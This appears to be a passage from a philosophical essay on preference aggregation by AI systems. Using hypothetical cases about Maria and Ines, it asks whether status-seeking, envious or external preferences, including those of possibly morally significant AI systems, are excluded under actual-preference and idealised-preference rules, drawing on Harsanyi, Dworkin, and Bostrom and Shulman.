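Some people might still want to stand above others even if they knew all the facts and felt perfectly calm. Harsanyi thought that even true preferences of this kind could be antisocial, so he excluded envy in a separate step. Learning that evolution produced the desire for standing wouldn't show that it was a mistake, since evolution also produced parents' love for their children.

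One could also ask whether a person approves of having the wish. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that some theories of well-being count only preferences that people endorse in this way. Many people are ashamed of envy but proud of their ambition, so reflection might weaken the wish to excel less than it weakens the wish to see others have less. This is a guess, because no experiment can put people in Harsanyi's ideal state.

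If AI is to serve actual preferences without exclusions, Maria's wish counts in proportion to its strength, even if it rests on a mistake. Anyone who cares as much about AI systems' wealth as about other people's, and has a γ above one third, prefers world 1, and the AI must weigh that preference. But the same rule requires it to weigh racist wishes, and the wish of any AI system with moral status to outrank humans.

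If the AI serves actual preferences but ignores external ones, Maria's wish doesn't count. Ines's lost salary still counts, as do damage to self-respect and the wish not to live under someone else's power, because these concern a person's own life. They would probably also count if the AI served idealised preferences, because they don't depend on a mistake or a wish to see others do badly.

Even after idealising people's preferences, designers would have to decide whether to exclude a wish to be above others that survives reflection. Harsanyi's and Dworkin's arguments for excluding it apply to considered wishes as much as to hasty ones. Those arguments seem strong if AI systems have interests that the wish would frustrate, but much weaker if the systems are only machines. Until people know which is true, they could follow Bostrom and Shulman's advice to avoid making too many permanent choices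 early. That might mean leaving Maria's galaxy unassigned for now, although anyone who could have used it would be worse off for the delay.
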